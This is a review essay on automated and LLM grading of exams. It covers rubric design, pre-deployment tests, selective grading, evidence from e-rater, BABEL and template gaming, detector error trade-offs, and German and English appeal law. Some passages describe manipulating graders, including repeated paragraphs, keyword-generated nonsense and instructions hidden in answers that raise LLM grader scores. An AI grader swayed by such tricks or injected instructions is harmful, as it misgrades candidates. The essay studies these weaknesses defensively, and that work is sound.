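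LLM graders have been too lenient with some alternative answers and too harsh with others. In one harsh case, from *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025), a strong student made a sign error and then reasoned correctly from the wrong result. The teaching assistant gave credit for the later work, but GPT-5 marked the next step wrong as well, and it was generally unable to award points for correct work that followed an error. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a grader could penalise the same conceptual error at several checkpoints and again as a "major error", which could reduce a partly correct proof's score to 0 out of 7.

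Others are too generous. *RealMath-Eval* reports a student who simplified a function wrongly and used the result for the rest of the problem. The LLM identified the mistake but still credited the later steps, giving 11 marks out of 14 where the expert gave 2. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash treated an incorrect substitution as a small numerical slip and gave 4 out of 5, but the human marker thought it invalidated the rest of the calculation and gave 1. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applied a valid theorem to a wrongly defined graph, which made the theorem meaningless. An LLM that added up marks item by item from the rubric missed this, and repeated runs gave nearly the same mark, so averaging them would not have helped.

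An instruction to "allow follow-on errors" is therefore too vague. Nagl proposes that each criterion should state whether the grader compares the step with the correct answer or with the candidate's own earlier decision. The rubric writer also needs to specify which errors rule out credit for later steps. A reasonable test is whether the later work is still as hard as it would have been without the error. Adding 5 to 49 is as hard as adding 6 to 49, but a proof about the wrong function may be much easier than the one the question asked for.

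The same approach applies when a candidate answers no to question A without a defensible argument. The grader judges the later steps on the basis of that answer, and the examiner decides how many marks to deduct for the answer. Any new mistake in a later step still counts against the candidate.

### Tests before use

An LLM may not apply even a well-written rubric as intended. Nagl proposes several tests to run before the LLM grades any real exam, including one in which a rewritten answer must keep its credit. A blank answer, an off-topic answer and a copy of the question's facts should all score near zero, and the reference answer should score high. Each of the remaining tests changes one thing in a real answer.

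| Change to the answer | Permitted effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Rewrite it to follow a defensible alternative path | Keeps its credit |
| Pad it with text that adds nothing | No gain |
| Paraphrase it without changing the reasoning | No change |
| Remove a decisive reason | Loses the credit for that reason |
| Add an instruction addressed to the grader | No change |
| Add an invented authority | No gain |
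| Change an early decision and keep later steps consistent with it | Changes only as the rule on follow-on errors allows |

The tests have to be used together because a grader can pass one and fail another. A grader that credits everything will pass the test with the alternative path, and only the test with the missing reason will reveal the problem. One that ignores everything outside the reference answer won't reward padding, but it will also reject the alternative path.

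A few tests prove little, however. A grader that refused credit to a quarter of all defensible alternatives would still pass ten independent tests in a row about 6% of the time. Ruling out a refusal rate of 5% with similar confidence takes about 60 tests with no failures. Even then, an expert can only write alternatives that they have thought of. Past scripts in which examiners credited an unlisted solution would make better test material where they exist.

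### Letting the machine abstain

In selective grading, the AI system grades the answers it can grade reliably, and people grade the rest. It is difficult to sort the answers into these two groups without first grading them all by hand. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), which covers quizzes from nearly 800 students at UC Irvine, still lists this as an open problem.

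Kortemeyer and his co-authors tried one method on 342 first-year calculus exams. GPT-5 graded every rubric item, and a statistical model then used the pattern of its grades to estimate how likely each student was to get each item right:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. If the AI's score s, between 0 and 1, differs from p by more than a set limit, a person reviews the item. For example, if the model predicts a .9 probability that a strong student will succeed and the AI gives a 0, the gap is .9, so the item is reviewed.

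The researchers compared the AI's totals with the teaching assistants' using R², which is 1 when the two sets of totals lie exactly on a straight line. R² was .85 without a filter. With a limit of .3, the system accepted 81% of the items and R² rose to .89. A stricter version lowered the limit to .2 and also sent people every item on which the AI gave less than a tenth of the credit. That raised R² to .95, which the researchers treat as human-level accuracy, but people had to grade about 70% of the items.

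For a student with an unusual solution, the two versions differ more than these figures suggest. If a weak student solves a hard item by a method the AI doesn't recognise, the AI gives 0. The model had predicted a low probability of success (p = .1), so the gap is only .1 and the looser version accepts the wrong zero. The stricter version sends every zero to a person, including this one.

Checking every zero takes a lot of work. The AI's average total was 7.89 out of about 18 points, so roughly half of the items must have scored zero. But those zeros include any answers that the AI wrongly refused credit. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) describes an earlier physics study that set aside every question part on which the AI had given no points, assuming the student had skipped it. The assistants had given some credit on 43% of those parts.

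Newer models have made this less of a problem. Kortemeyer had GPT-6 Astra grade 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams, with a prompt that accepted equivalent derivations and consistent work after an earlier error. R² was .94 before any filtering. The model then flagged parts for human review, and R² was .98 on the remaining 62.8% of grading decisions. Reasons for flagging included illegible writing, conflicting answers and ambiguities in the rubric, but a zero alone was not a reason. If the model confidently mistook an unusual solution for a wrong one, it would not flag it. Nagl would send unforeseen solution paths, zeros and marks near the pass line to the examiner regardless of the model's confidence, which would save examiners less work.

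Kortemeyer also warns against reading too much into R² after filtering. Each student's total then covers only the accepted work, so students with more accepted work tend to have higher totals from both graders. If a filter accepted only criteria on which the AI gave full credit, and the assistants credited exactly half of those in every exam, R² would be 1 even though the assistants disagreed with half of the AI's decisions.

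### The case for ranking answers instead

There is evidence that experts judge quality better without rubrics. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers and gave them 30 tasks of the kind that large American law firms handle. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers, following instructions to produce three levels of quality for each task. For any given task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared the same three in pairs.

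When the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements, the ranking from pairwise choices closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of .91, compared with .15 for the rubric scores. Pairwise comparison was also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement, compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring.

Much of the .91 comes from pooling many lawyers' choices. A single pairwise choice favoured the better answer 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the rubric scores and 50% for guessing. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels, and if each one independently picks the better answer 67% of the time, the majority will pick it about 93% of the time. Adding more lawyers would not necessarily have made the rubric scores accurate, because if the criteria don't cover a difference between two answers, no lawyer's score can reflect it. In about three-quarters of the comparisons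 on a single criterion, both answers received the same points.

The pairwise result has its own weakness, because the better answer was nearly always the longer one. In 300 repeat comparisons, the researchers replaced the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one, and the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so this doesn't prove bias, but a grader that behaved this way might well fail the padding test. The study also provides little evidence about defensible alternatives, because its answers were designed to differ in quality rather than to reach different sound conclusions.

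Even so, the result is a serious problem for the assumption that an expert's rubric captures what experts value. The best reply is still Nagl's objection that a ranking comes without reasons. A history student who learns only that their essay lost 14 of its 20 comparisons has no reason to dispute, but with a rubric they could learn that it got no points for causes because a shortage of credit was not on the list, and contest that decision. Yang and colleagues accept that rubrics let people audit each criterion, which pooled preferences don't.

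That advantage depends on reasons that someone can check. Nagl wants the grader to quote the passage that earns each point, and a program to confirm that the passage is in the answer. The program can't check whether the passage means what the grader takes it to mean, or whether it deserves the points. When the grader refuses a point, there is often no passage to quote, so the grader has to state what is missing.

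Graders might be able to compare answers with each other and still give reasons for their grades. Nagl reports that on American law exams, an LLM that compared answers with each other using the professor's rubric did about as well as one that used the rubric to score them. Nagl found no test of comparisons that give a reason for each criterion. In the meantime, examiners could use rankings to check their rubrics. If experts who compare whole answers keep preferring one that the rubric scores lower, the examiner can compare the two and look for what the rubric left out.

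## How automated graders have been gamed and what the defences cost

An automated grader can reward a bad answer as well as deny credit to a good one, and once people know which features it measures, some will write to produce those features. Most of the evidence on gaming concerns essay scorers, and much of it concerns e-rater, a product of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL.

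### An invitation to fool the scorer

For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to trick e-rater, the automated grader that ETS began using to score GRE essays in 2008. The writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing tests, and they received a description of how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it looked for. The researchers asked each writer for two essays on each of two GRE prompts, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low.

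Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays and made predictions for 54 of them. Two trained readers scored every essay from 1 to 6 without knowing what its writer was trying to do, and the average of their scores served as the mark it deserved. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes the research team's summary of the results.

| Writer's prediction | Essays | Prediction correct | Correct, and e-rater off by a point or more |
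|---|---|---|---|
| e-rater will score it too high | 30 | 26 (87%) | 20 |
| e-rater will score it too low | 24 | 10 (42%) | 6 |

The most effective trick was to repeat paragraphs several times. Writers also succeeded by repeating one paragraph with a reworded first sentence, a few new key words and the remaining sentences in a different order. Others rambled or argued illogically but kept using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. NCTE's *Position Statement on Machine Scoring* (2013), from an American association of English teachers, adds that e-rater gave the top mark of 6 to some essays that human readers scored very low. The essays it marked down unfairly had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

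The 87% figure slightly overstates the writers' skill at fooling e-rater. At that time e-rater's scores clustered in the middle of the scale, so a deliberately bad essay would tend to score too high without any trick, and a difference of half a point counted as success. But clustering can't explain why a page of repeated paragraphs scored a 6.

The experiment also shows that a high agreement rate on ordinary essays may not hold for essays written to fool the grader. In another study by the same team, e-rater came within a point of the human score 93% of the time on ordinary essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students. On the essays written to fool it, the figure was 65%, while the two human readers came within a point of each other 92% of the time. A validation study on honest essays measures how well the grader's features predict quality when nobody is trying to manipulate them.

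ETS responded with a filter. According to *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), later versions of e-rater flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them to human raters without an e-rater score.

### Nonsense from a few keywords

Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT, decided to test a possible defence of essay scorers, that expert writers might fool them but students could not. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL), a program less intelligent than any student. It took them four weeks, meeting once a week, according to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020).

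BABEL generates an essay of about 500 words from one to three keywords. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that it builds on the Dada Engine, a program that produces random text from a set of rules for assembling sentences. For example, the questions "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" and "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" come from two different essays and fill in the same pattern with a keyword or a related word and some rare vocabulary. Both essays go on to include a sentence that begins "The reply to this query is that". The essays are mostly grammatical and have paragraphs and transitions, but they are meaningless.

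BABEL essays got high scores from all four scorers the team could access: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of IntelliMetric, and EASE, which MIT had developed for the online course provider edX. Pearson, another large testing company, refused to give Perelman access to its scorer, so the experiment doesn't cover it.

The team reached e-rater through a paid website where people practise for the GRE. The site accepted up to 1,000 words, so for most submissions Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. *BABEL Generator* lists the score and length of each of the 38 essays that e-rater scored. None scored below 4 out of 6, and the scores follow length closely.

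| Length of the BABEL essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 536 words | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558 to 946 words | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 955 to 998 words | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The comments with the top scores praised essays for taking "a clear and insightful position on the issue". The site did not score one other essay because its 1,071 words exceeded the limit. In 2019 the news site Motherboard repeated the experiment with two BABEL essays, and each scored 4 out of 6.

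The practice site used e-rater alone. On the real GRE, a trained human also scores each essay, and a second human replaces e-rater if the two scores differ by too much, so a BABEL essay could not have got a 6. BABEL is therefore evidence about what e-rater measures, and a much more serious warning for tests that have no human reader.

### Why the nonsense scored well

Essay scorers use proxies, which are countable features that tend to accompany good writing. Ellis Page, who developed the first such system in the 1960s, explained that a computer could not judge whether a student had chosen apt words, but it could count the uncommon ones, and students with better diction tend to use more of them. E-rater similarly estimates the sophistication of the vocabulary from how rare and how long the words are. Perelman says it assesses organisation and development by counting the paragraphs and measuring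 their average length.

A proxy can predict quality very well among people who don't know about it, then stop predicting it once they find out. Perelman compares it to a wall of books in a house. The owner is probably well read, but an interior decorator can also buy books by the foot.

E-rater's formula also had no check for implausibly high values. Cahill and her co-authors at ETS compared BABEL essays with good-faith essays by candidates that had similar e-rater scores. The two sets had essentially no overlap in vocabulary sophistication, as e-rater measured it, in any of the five writing tasks. E-rater still applied its usual weights. Because rarer words had predicted better marks within the normal range, vocabulary far outside that range also earned a high mark.

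A candidate who memorises a few impressive synonyms probably gains very little. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score didn't change for 80 to 90% of the essays. Perelman reasonably objects that 5% is only ten words in an essay of 200. The experiment also changed only vocabulary, whereas BABEL pushed up vocabulary, length and paragraphing together.

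Length is the easiest proxy to exploit. In Rangel and Davalos's small research formula, doubling the number of words adds 1.39 × ln(2), or about 0.96, to the essay's position on the scale. The cut-points between marks are 0.65 to 0.95 apart. If the extra text did not affect the output of the three LLMs that supply the rest of the formula, pasting an essay in twice would therefore raise a mark of 2, 3, 4 or 5 by at least one.

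The same proxy harms people who write concisely. Perelman reports that Mark Shermis, a strong advocate of automated scoring, ran the Gettysburg Address through several early scorers. The speech is 271 words long and got only 2s and 3s.

### What candidates do in real exams

Candidates can't run BABEL in an exam hall, but some have found simpler ways to fool automated graders. Diane Ravitch's blog (2018) reproduces a report from Utah, where machines alone graded the state's tests. A state assessment official recalled a student who filled a page with the letter "b" and got a good score. Other students wrote one good paragraph and copied it four times to make a five-paragraph essay, the trick that had worked best against e-rater in 2001. Some padded their essays with long quotations from the text they were supposed to analyse. These are one official's anecdotes and don't show how common such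 tricks were, but they contradict the claim that only experts can fool an automated grader.

Memorising text is a more organised form of gaming, and it is common in English proficiency tests, where a score can decide whether someone gets a visa or a university place. Memorising a whole essay is impractical if the exam draws on a large pool of questions, so candidates learn templates instead. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade in templates for the Pearson Test of English. One template from the web opens with a "colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank for the topic. The rest is about 200 words of ready-made argument with a few more blanks, and it would suit almost any question.

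Pearson built a detector that compares each essay with known templates and the wording of the question, then measures how much of the text could be the candidate's own. In a test on 106 essays, it flagged 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates (58%) and none of the 51 that human experts considered mostly or entirely original. Pearson had set a high threshold to avoid accusing honest candidates, accepting that the detector would miss many templated essays.

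Even the experts found it hard to say what counted as gaming. Pairs of raters gave yes-or-no judgements on 4,000 essays and agreed on 77% of them, with a kappa of .446. Some candidates began with a memorised opening and then wrote a good deal themselves. Raters also tended to give a template the benefit of the doubt at first, and recognised it only after seeing nearly the same words from several candidates.

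After Pearson released the first version of its detector, the detection rate fell steadily because candidates switched to new templates, on the advice of influencers who told them that the algorithm had changed. Each update brought a jump in detections and then another decline. One encouraging effect was that online advisers increasingly told candidates to write about the actual question and check their grammar, so a detector can do some good if the easiest way to evade it is to write a better essay.

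Memorised text may also distort comparisons between groups. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. The ETS researchers suggested this might be because coaching schools have students memorise long passages that are grammatical but slightly off topic. Perelman gives another possible reason, that e-rater misses about half of the errors with "a" and "the", which are common among Mandarin speakers. The average alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and it would be unfair to treat it as evidence that any particular candidate gamed the test.

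### The ETS detector

ETS responded to BABEL with a much larger study than Perelman's, which confirmed his main finding. Cahill and colleagues generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 prompts from five writing tasks in a graduate admissions test, a test for future teachers and a test of English. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none as suspicious. A 2016 version with new features, including a measure of coherence, gave lower scores on some tasks but still scored the essays much too high.

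The researchers then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from genuine ones using the features that e-rater already computes. The classifier, a random forest, takes a majority vote among many decision trees. After training on 80% of the essays, it correctly classified all of the remaining 41,260, of which 21,851 came from BABEL and 19,409 from candidates.

That result doesn't show how often the detector would flag essays in a real exam, where nearly all essays are genuine, so the researchers ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged 90, about one in 4,800. (The paper's abstract gives 76, but that is the count for one of the five tasks.) Human raters had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, for instance because they were off topic, and had given 31 a score of 1 and one a score of 2.

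On these figures the detector does almost no harm. A flagged essay in a high-stakes test goes to a second human reader, and the essays it flagged were very weak anyway. But it flagged essays far more often on one task, in which learners of English compare two sources. It flagged 76 essays there, about one in 1,800, compared with one in 21,000 on the other four tasks combined. The flagged essay reproduced in the paper is a misspelt summary of a text about flatworms, with odd word choices such as "characteristic predators". Unlike BABEL's confident-sounding nonsense, it looks like the work of someone struggling with English, perhaps with the help of a thesaurus.

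Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem" because no candidate can use BABEL during an exam, and he thinks it mainly served public relations. Candidates can, however, learn to inflate their prose and memorise rare words, and he is almost certain that the detector would miss an essay by someone who did this. He also points out that the 2016 version of the grader still gave BABEL's nonsense moderate to high scores, even though ETS could now flag it. On one of the English tasks, that version gave nearly every BABEL essay a 5.

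ETS's researchers concede much of this. They write that a student is unlikely to produce such text in a test, and that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable prose may be harder to identify. They also doubt that a smaller amount of nonsense would fool e-rater as well as BABEL did, and the experiment with synonyms gives them some support. Perelman is right that the detector doesn't fix the underlying weakness. There is less evidence for his claim that coaching in rare words raises scores than for his claim about length. The two BABEL essays that scored 4 in 2019 came a year after the paper, so the detector either was not running on them or missed them.

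### Why broader filters catch honest writers

A detector that recognises one trick is easy to avoid, so a better one would look for what the tricks have in common. Cahill and colleagues also tried this. BABEL essays lack cohesion, meaning that their words are largely unrelated. The researchers measured how closely each pair of content words in an essay was related in meaning and averaged the results. They hoped a low average would expose nonsense from any source.

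Cohesion separated BABEL essays from honest ones well on four of the five tasks, but not on the comparison of two sources. For that task, the researchers report a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of .60. If an examiner flags every essay below a cohesion cutoff, this statistic is the largest gap that any cutoff can produce between the share of BABEL essays flagged and the share of honest essays flagged. A filter strict enough to catch 90% of the BABEL essays would therefore also flag at least 30% of the honest ones.

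That error rate would be too high for most exams, but much lower rates also cause problems when gaming is rare. Suppose 100,000 people take an exam, and a filter catches 90% of gamed essays and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones.

| Gamed essays among 100,000 | Gamed essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that fall on honest writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,000 | 900 | 9% |
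| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 999 | 92% |

The filter is equally accurate in all three rows, and only the number of people gaming the exam changes. In the last row, a flagged candidate is almost certainly honest, but an examiner who knows that the filter "catches 90% and is wrong about 1%" may easily conclude that the candidate is almost certainly cheating. The same arithmetic applies to Perelman's objection. If no candidate ever submits a BABEL essay, every flag from a BABEL detector falls on a genuine essay, however accurate the detector was in the laboratory.

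Tests of detectors are rarely large enough to rule out an error rate of this size. Pearson's detector wrongly flagged none of 51 essays in a test, but a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of honest essays would still have about a 7% chance of the same result. Pearson therefore also runs each new version on recent exam essays before putting it into use, and has people check a sample of those it flags.

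A filter for odd text is more likely to wrongly flag honest candidates with an unusual style, some of whom write unusually because they write well. The average error rate hides this. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 candidates have an unusual style and receive half of the roughly 1,000 false flags. One in four of them is then flagged, compared with about one in 200 of the other candidates. A literary allusion probably lowers an essay's measured cohesion because it brings in words from a distant subject. An essay that explains a war through the price of credit might score lower for the same reason. E-rater marked down allusive essays in the 2001 experiment, so a cohesion filter could penalise the same writers again.

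How much this matters depends on what happens after an essay is flagged. If a human reads it, even the last row of the table means only about 1,100 extra readings for 100,000 candidates, and an honest writer with an unusual style may benefit from a human reader. If no human is available, the flag decides the mark. Cahill and colleagues suggest reporting a score of 0 in such cases and give online practice tests as an example. That is harmless in a practice test, but in an exam graded only by machines, the same rule would fail an honest candidate for using unusual vocabulary.

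An exam board therefore has to choose between narrow and broad filters, and both have flaws. A narrow filter, such as a search for repeated paragraphs or a known template, rarely flags an honest essay, but candidates find ways around it and the board has to keep updating it. A broad filter may catch tricks nobody has thought of yet, but it also flags original writing. For a high-stakes exam, narrow filters backed by a human reader seem the better choice, because missing a few templated essays does less harm than discouraging good candidates from writing in their own way.

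### Fluent text and LLM graders

A current LLM would probably recognise a BABEL essay as gibberish. It has more trouble marking text that is fluent and on topic but wrong. Candidates can now use AI to produce such text in seconds, but ETS notes that AI-written essays are chiefly a concern for unsupervised assignments, because a supervised test can restrict access to the tools. LLM graders also have their own weakness, in that instructions hidden in an answer still often raise its score.

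Part of the problem lies in the rubric and arises with human graders too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the marks that three university students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 Korean essays. School pupils had written six of the essays, and four LLMs, all well behind current ones, had written the other 24. On a rubric worth 100 points, the LLM essays averaged 71.79 and the pupils' essays 53.44.

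Two of the sixteen criteria, correct spelling and a suitably formal style, account for 8.19 of those points, or 45% of the gap. LLM essays got the maximum mark for spelling every time, and for style 70 times out of 72. The pupils had the highest or joint-highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing. Nobody was trying to game the rubric, but half of its points were for expression, and LLM essays easily earn many of those.

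The study is small, and its readers had helped write the rubric after learning which features distinguished LLM essays. They also guessed the source of each essay as they scored it, which may have affected the marks. Still, the three readers agreed poorly on creativity and natural phrasing. This is worrying because an exam board that chose criteria by how well graders agree would have dropped the ones on which the pupils did best and kept those that any LLM can satisfy.

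The clearest failure of an LLM grader in this area comes from a Polish study in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave high marks to three AI-written judgments that the examiners had failed. For the study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three LLMs for the exam that selects members of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts.

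| Part of the mark (maximum) | Examiners: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Bielik | GPT-4o as grader: the same three |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
| Language (10) | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total (100) | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

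The pass mark was 50. The judgments applied provisions wrongly, and at least one cited an article that does not exist, but GPT-4o gave each of them 28 out of 30 for their use of the law. Provisions and facts together account for more than three-quarters of the difference between GPT-4o's totals and the examiners' totals. On language, GPT-4o and the examiners were only one point apart for the two better judgments. The examiners found the worst judgment close to unintelligible, but GPT-4o barely distinguished it from the others.

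Good prose initially swayed the examiners too. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments seemed legally sound to them at first, and that the errors emerged only when the examiners, unlike the AI grader, read more closely.

This was one case with three answers, and GPT-4o is an old model. Newer models seem to check legal provisions more carefully. In the Thai mock bar exam, Akarajaradwong and colleagues print the comments on an answer that one examiner gave 1 point and the other two gave 7 and 8. Three newer LLMs gave it between 5.5 and 6. Claude 4.6 Opus identified the section that the candidate had failed to cite, called it decisive, and took the omission into account in its score of 5.5. But this was a single answer with some merit, so it can't show how the same model would grade a polished judgment with no substance.

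Some defences against empty fluency do very little harm to honest writers. A program can look up every article that an answer cites and report those that do not exist. This would have exposed the invented provision in Poland, and it would not penalise a candidate for an unusual but real argument. It would not have caught the real provisions that the judgments misapplied, because a grader has to know the law to find those. Telling an LLM to be suspicious of polished writing would be a much worse remedy, because many of the candidates who write well also know the subject.

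## When a disputed grade counts as wrong in law and regulation

A student may lose an appeal even after convincing several experts that a sound answer was marked too low, because whoever hears the appeal applies a particular test for error. German courts ask whether the answer is defensible. English exam boards ask whether a reasonable marker could have given the mark. American courts rarely ask more than whether the teacher used professional judgement at all. Judges and regulators developed these tests for human graders, and it isn't obvious how they apply to a machine.

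### Answer latitude in German law

On 17 April 1991, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided two groups of complaints about professional exams. In the first, candidates in the state law exams, which control entry to the legal professions, disputed how examiners had assessed their work. The second came from candidates in medical exams, who had sat multiple-choice papers for which the exam authority fixed the right answers in advance. The court's file numbers, given in Pernice-Warnke's article for law students, *Ausgewählte verfassungsrechtliche Fragen am Beispiel der Ersten Juristischen Prüfung*, date the complaints to between 1981 and 1987, so the longest-running case had taken about ten years.

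Until then, candidates had little chance of winning such a case. Rozek (2023), in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht*, a history of the case law, explains that the administrative courts let examiners decide whether an answer was right. The courts recognised no general rule against marking a correct answer wrong. They intervened only if the examiner's misjudgement was so glaring that the result was completely untenable.

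The Constitutional Court held that this violated the freedom to choose an occupation and the right to effective protection by the courts. A professional exam may exclude people who lack the minimum competence for the profession, but failing someone for a sound answer does not serve that purpose. Where a question leaves room for different views, the examiner has some latitude in grading, and the candidate must have matching latitude in answering, which the court called the *Antwortspielraum* (answer latitude). An examiner must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued for it consistently and with weighty reasons.

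The medical decision applied the same idea to an answer key. The authority must not count an answer as wrong if it agrees with established medical findings that candidates could readily have found in the published literature, even if it contradicts the key. This is the closest precedent for machine grading, because nobody exercises judgement on an individual multiple-choice script. The people who wrote the key made all the decisions beforehand, and the court still allowed candidates to challenge those decisions.

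Answer latitude is limited to exams that affect someone's career, because it comes from the freedom to choose an occupation. It covers candidates who pass as well as those who fail. Pernice-Warnke quotes the court's observation that job prospects often depend on the grade too. Rozek adds that an examiner can deduct points when a candidate argues badly for a defensible minority view.

### What German courts check and what they leave to examiners

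The courts fully review technical questions, meaning those that specialists can debate by the standards of their own discipline, and call an expert witness if they need one. Examiners keep the final say on judgements specific to the exam, such as how difficult the question was, how persuasive the arguments are, how well the answer is organised and how heavily a mistake should count. For these judgements, a court checks only whether the examiner read the whole script correctly, applied the same standards to everyone, ignored irrelevant considerations and gave reasons that make sense and don't contradict each other.

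The Constitutional Court justified this restraint on grounds of fairness to other candidates. An examiner grades each script by comparison with many others, and a judge who sees only one script can't reconstruct that comparison. A judge who graded it anyway would hold the candidate who sued to a different standard from everyone else.

A March 2018 decision of the Federal Administrative Court, reproduced in Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Prüfungsrecht* (2018), shows how much depends on which side of this line a criticism falls. The candidate had failed the written part of the second state law exam, which he sat in December 2011. Two papers asked candidates to advise a client and cover every legal point that might help. The examiners marked him down for leaving points out, including several possible grounds for claiming compensation. He argued that the completeness of a legal analysis is a technical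 question, which would have entitled him to a full review.

The court disagreed, and the candidate lost the case more than six years after the exam. Specialists can say whether solving a legal problem requires a lawyer to examine a particular provision, so that is a technical question. But whether the candidate noticed all the issues that the task raised depends on what the examiner could expect from the task, and a court reviews only whether the examiner interpreted the task reasonably.

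An examiner who writes "wrong" next to a defensible argument breaks the law, but one who writes "incomplete" may well not. This seriously weakens answer latitude as a protection against rubric-based graders, which usually refuse credit for an unforeseen answer by recording that an expected element is missing. Suppose the history essay that blames a war on a shortage of credit belongs to a state exam for future teachers. If the grader comments that a credit shortage did not cause the war, the court can ask a historian whether the essay's view is defensible. If the comment is "no religious cause discussed", the candidate has to show that the question could not reasonably be read as requiring one. That is harder, though it might succeed if the question was simply "What caused the war?"

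Candidates also have to argue their objections in detail. In *Nachprüfung der ersten juristischen Staatsprüfung* (2020), the administrative court in Würzburg (VG Würzburg) ruled on the case of a woman who had failed the first state law exam for the second and last time. Both markers had given her 3 points out of 18 on each of her six papers, one point short of a pass. She objected to the grading of every paper and lost on all of them.

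Many of her objections only gave her own opinion of her work, for instance that she had examined a lease termination "very precisely" or that an omission was forgivable. Her lawyer argued that many objections could together establish an error even if none did so individually, which the court called plainly absurd. On one paper she defended a long passage about the conditions for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who fails to appear or respond. The court found the conditions irrelevant to the question and said that crediting the passage would be unfair to candidates who had correctly left it out. A candidate who departs from the expected solution therefore has to show why specialists would accept the departure. The error must also have affected the grade.

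### The examiners' duty to reconsider

Since courts barely review exam-specific judgements, German law gives candidates another way to contest them. The examiners must explain the main reasons for a grade, and a candidate who raises specific objections can require them to think again. This is the *Überdenkensverfahren*, or reconsideration procedure. Rozek sets out its main rules:

- The candidate must identify particular errors. Calling the grade "too strict" is not enough, but the authority must not demand too much detail either.
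- The objections go to the original examiners, because only they can question their own reasoning. Someone else takes over only in exceptional cases, for example if an examiner may be biased.
- Each examiner reconsiders independently and by the same standards as before.
- The grade must not fall as a result of correcting an error that harmed the candidate.

In one of these cases, a candidate in the second state law exam in North Rhine-Westphalia had 27 points from eight papers and needed 28, an average of 3.5, to reach the oral exam. After he objected, both examiners of a criminal law paper raised its grade from 6 to 7, which gave him the missing point. The exam office told them that they could reconsider only the specific points he had raised, so they lowered the grade to 6 again. He sued, and the courts restored the 7. The Federal Administrative Court confirmed that examiners may change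 their overall assessment even if none of the objections succeeds individually, as long as they apply the same standards.

The procedure guarantees that the examiners will honestly reconsider the grade, but not that the result will be correct. If they make another mistake while reconsidering, they have still fulfilled their duty, and the candidate has to take any technical error to court. Another obvious weakness is that the procedure relies on examiners admitting they were wrong. The argument for sending objections to the original examiners is that a new examiner would apply a new standard, so the candidate would again be graded differently from everyone else.

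### Marking errors and academic judgement in England

English exam boards also worry about giving appellants an unfair advantage, but they draw a different conclusion. For GCSEs and A levels, the main school qualifications, a school can ask the board to review a mark. A different marker then looks for a marking error, which Ofqual defines as a mark that could not reasonably have been awarded, given the student's answer, the mark scheme and the board's procedures. The error might result from an administrative slip, such as an unmarked page, from a failure to apply the mark scheme where no judgement was needed, or from an unreasonable use of academic judgement.

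If the reviewer finds no such error, the original mark stands, even if the reviewer would have given a different one. If reasonable markers could give an essay 3, 4 or 5 out of 6, a student who got 3 has no grounds for a higher mark, although a more generous marker might have given 5. Replacing one reasonable mark with another would give students who ask for a review a second chance that others don't get. The rule makes sense, but it means a student's mark still depends partly on who happened to mark the essay. Unlike a German reconsideration, an English review can also lower the mark.

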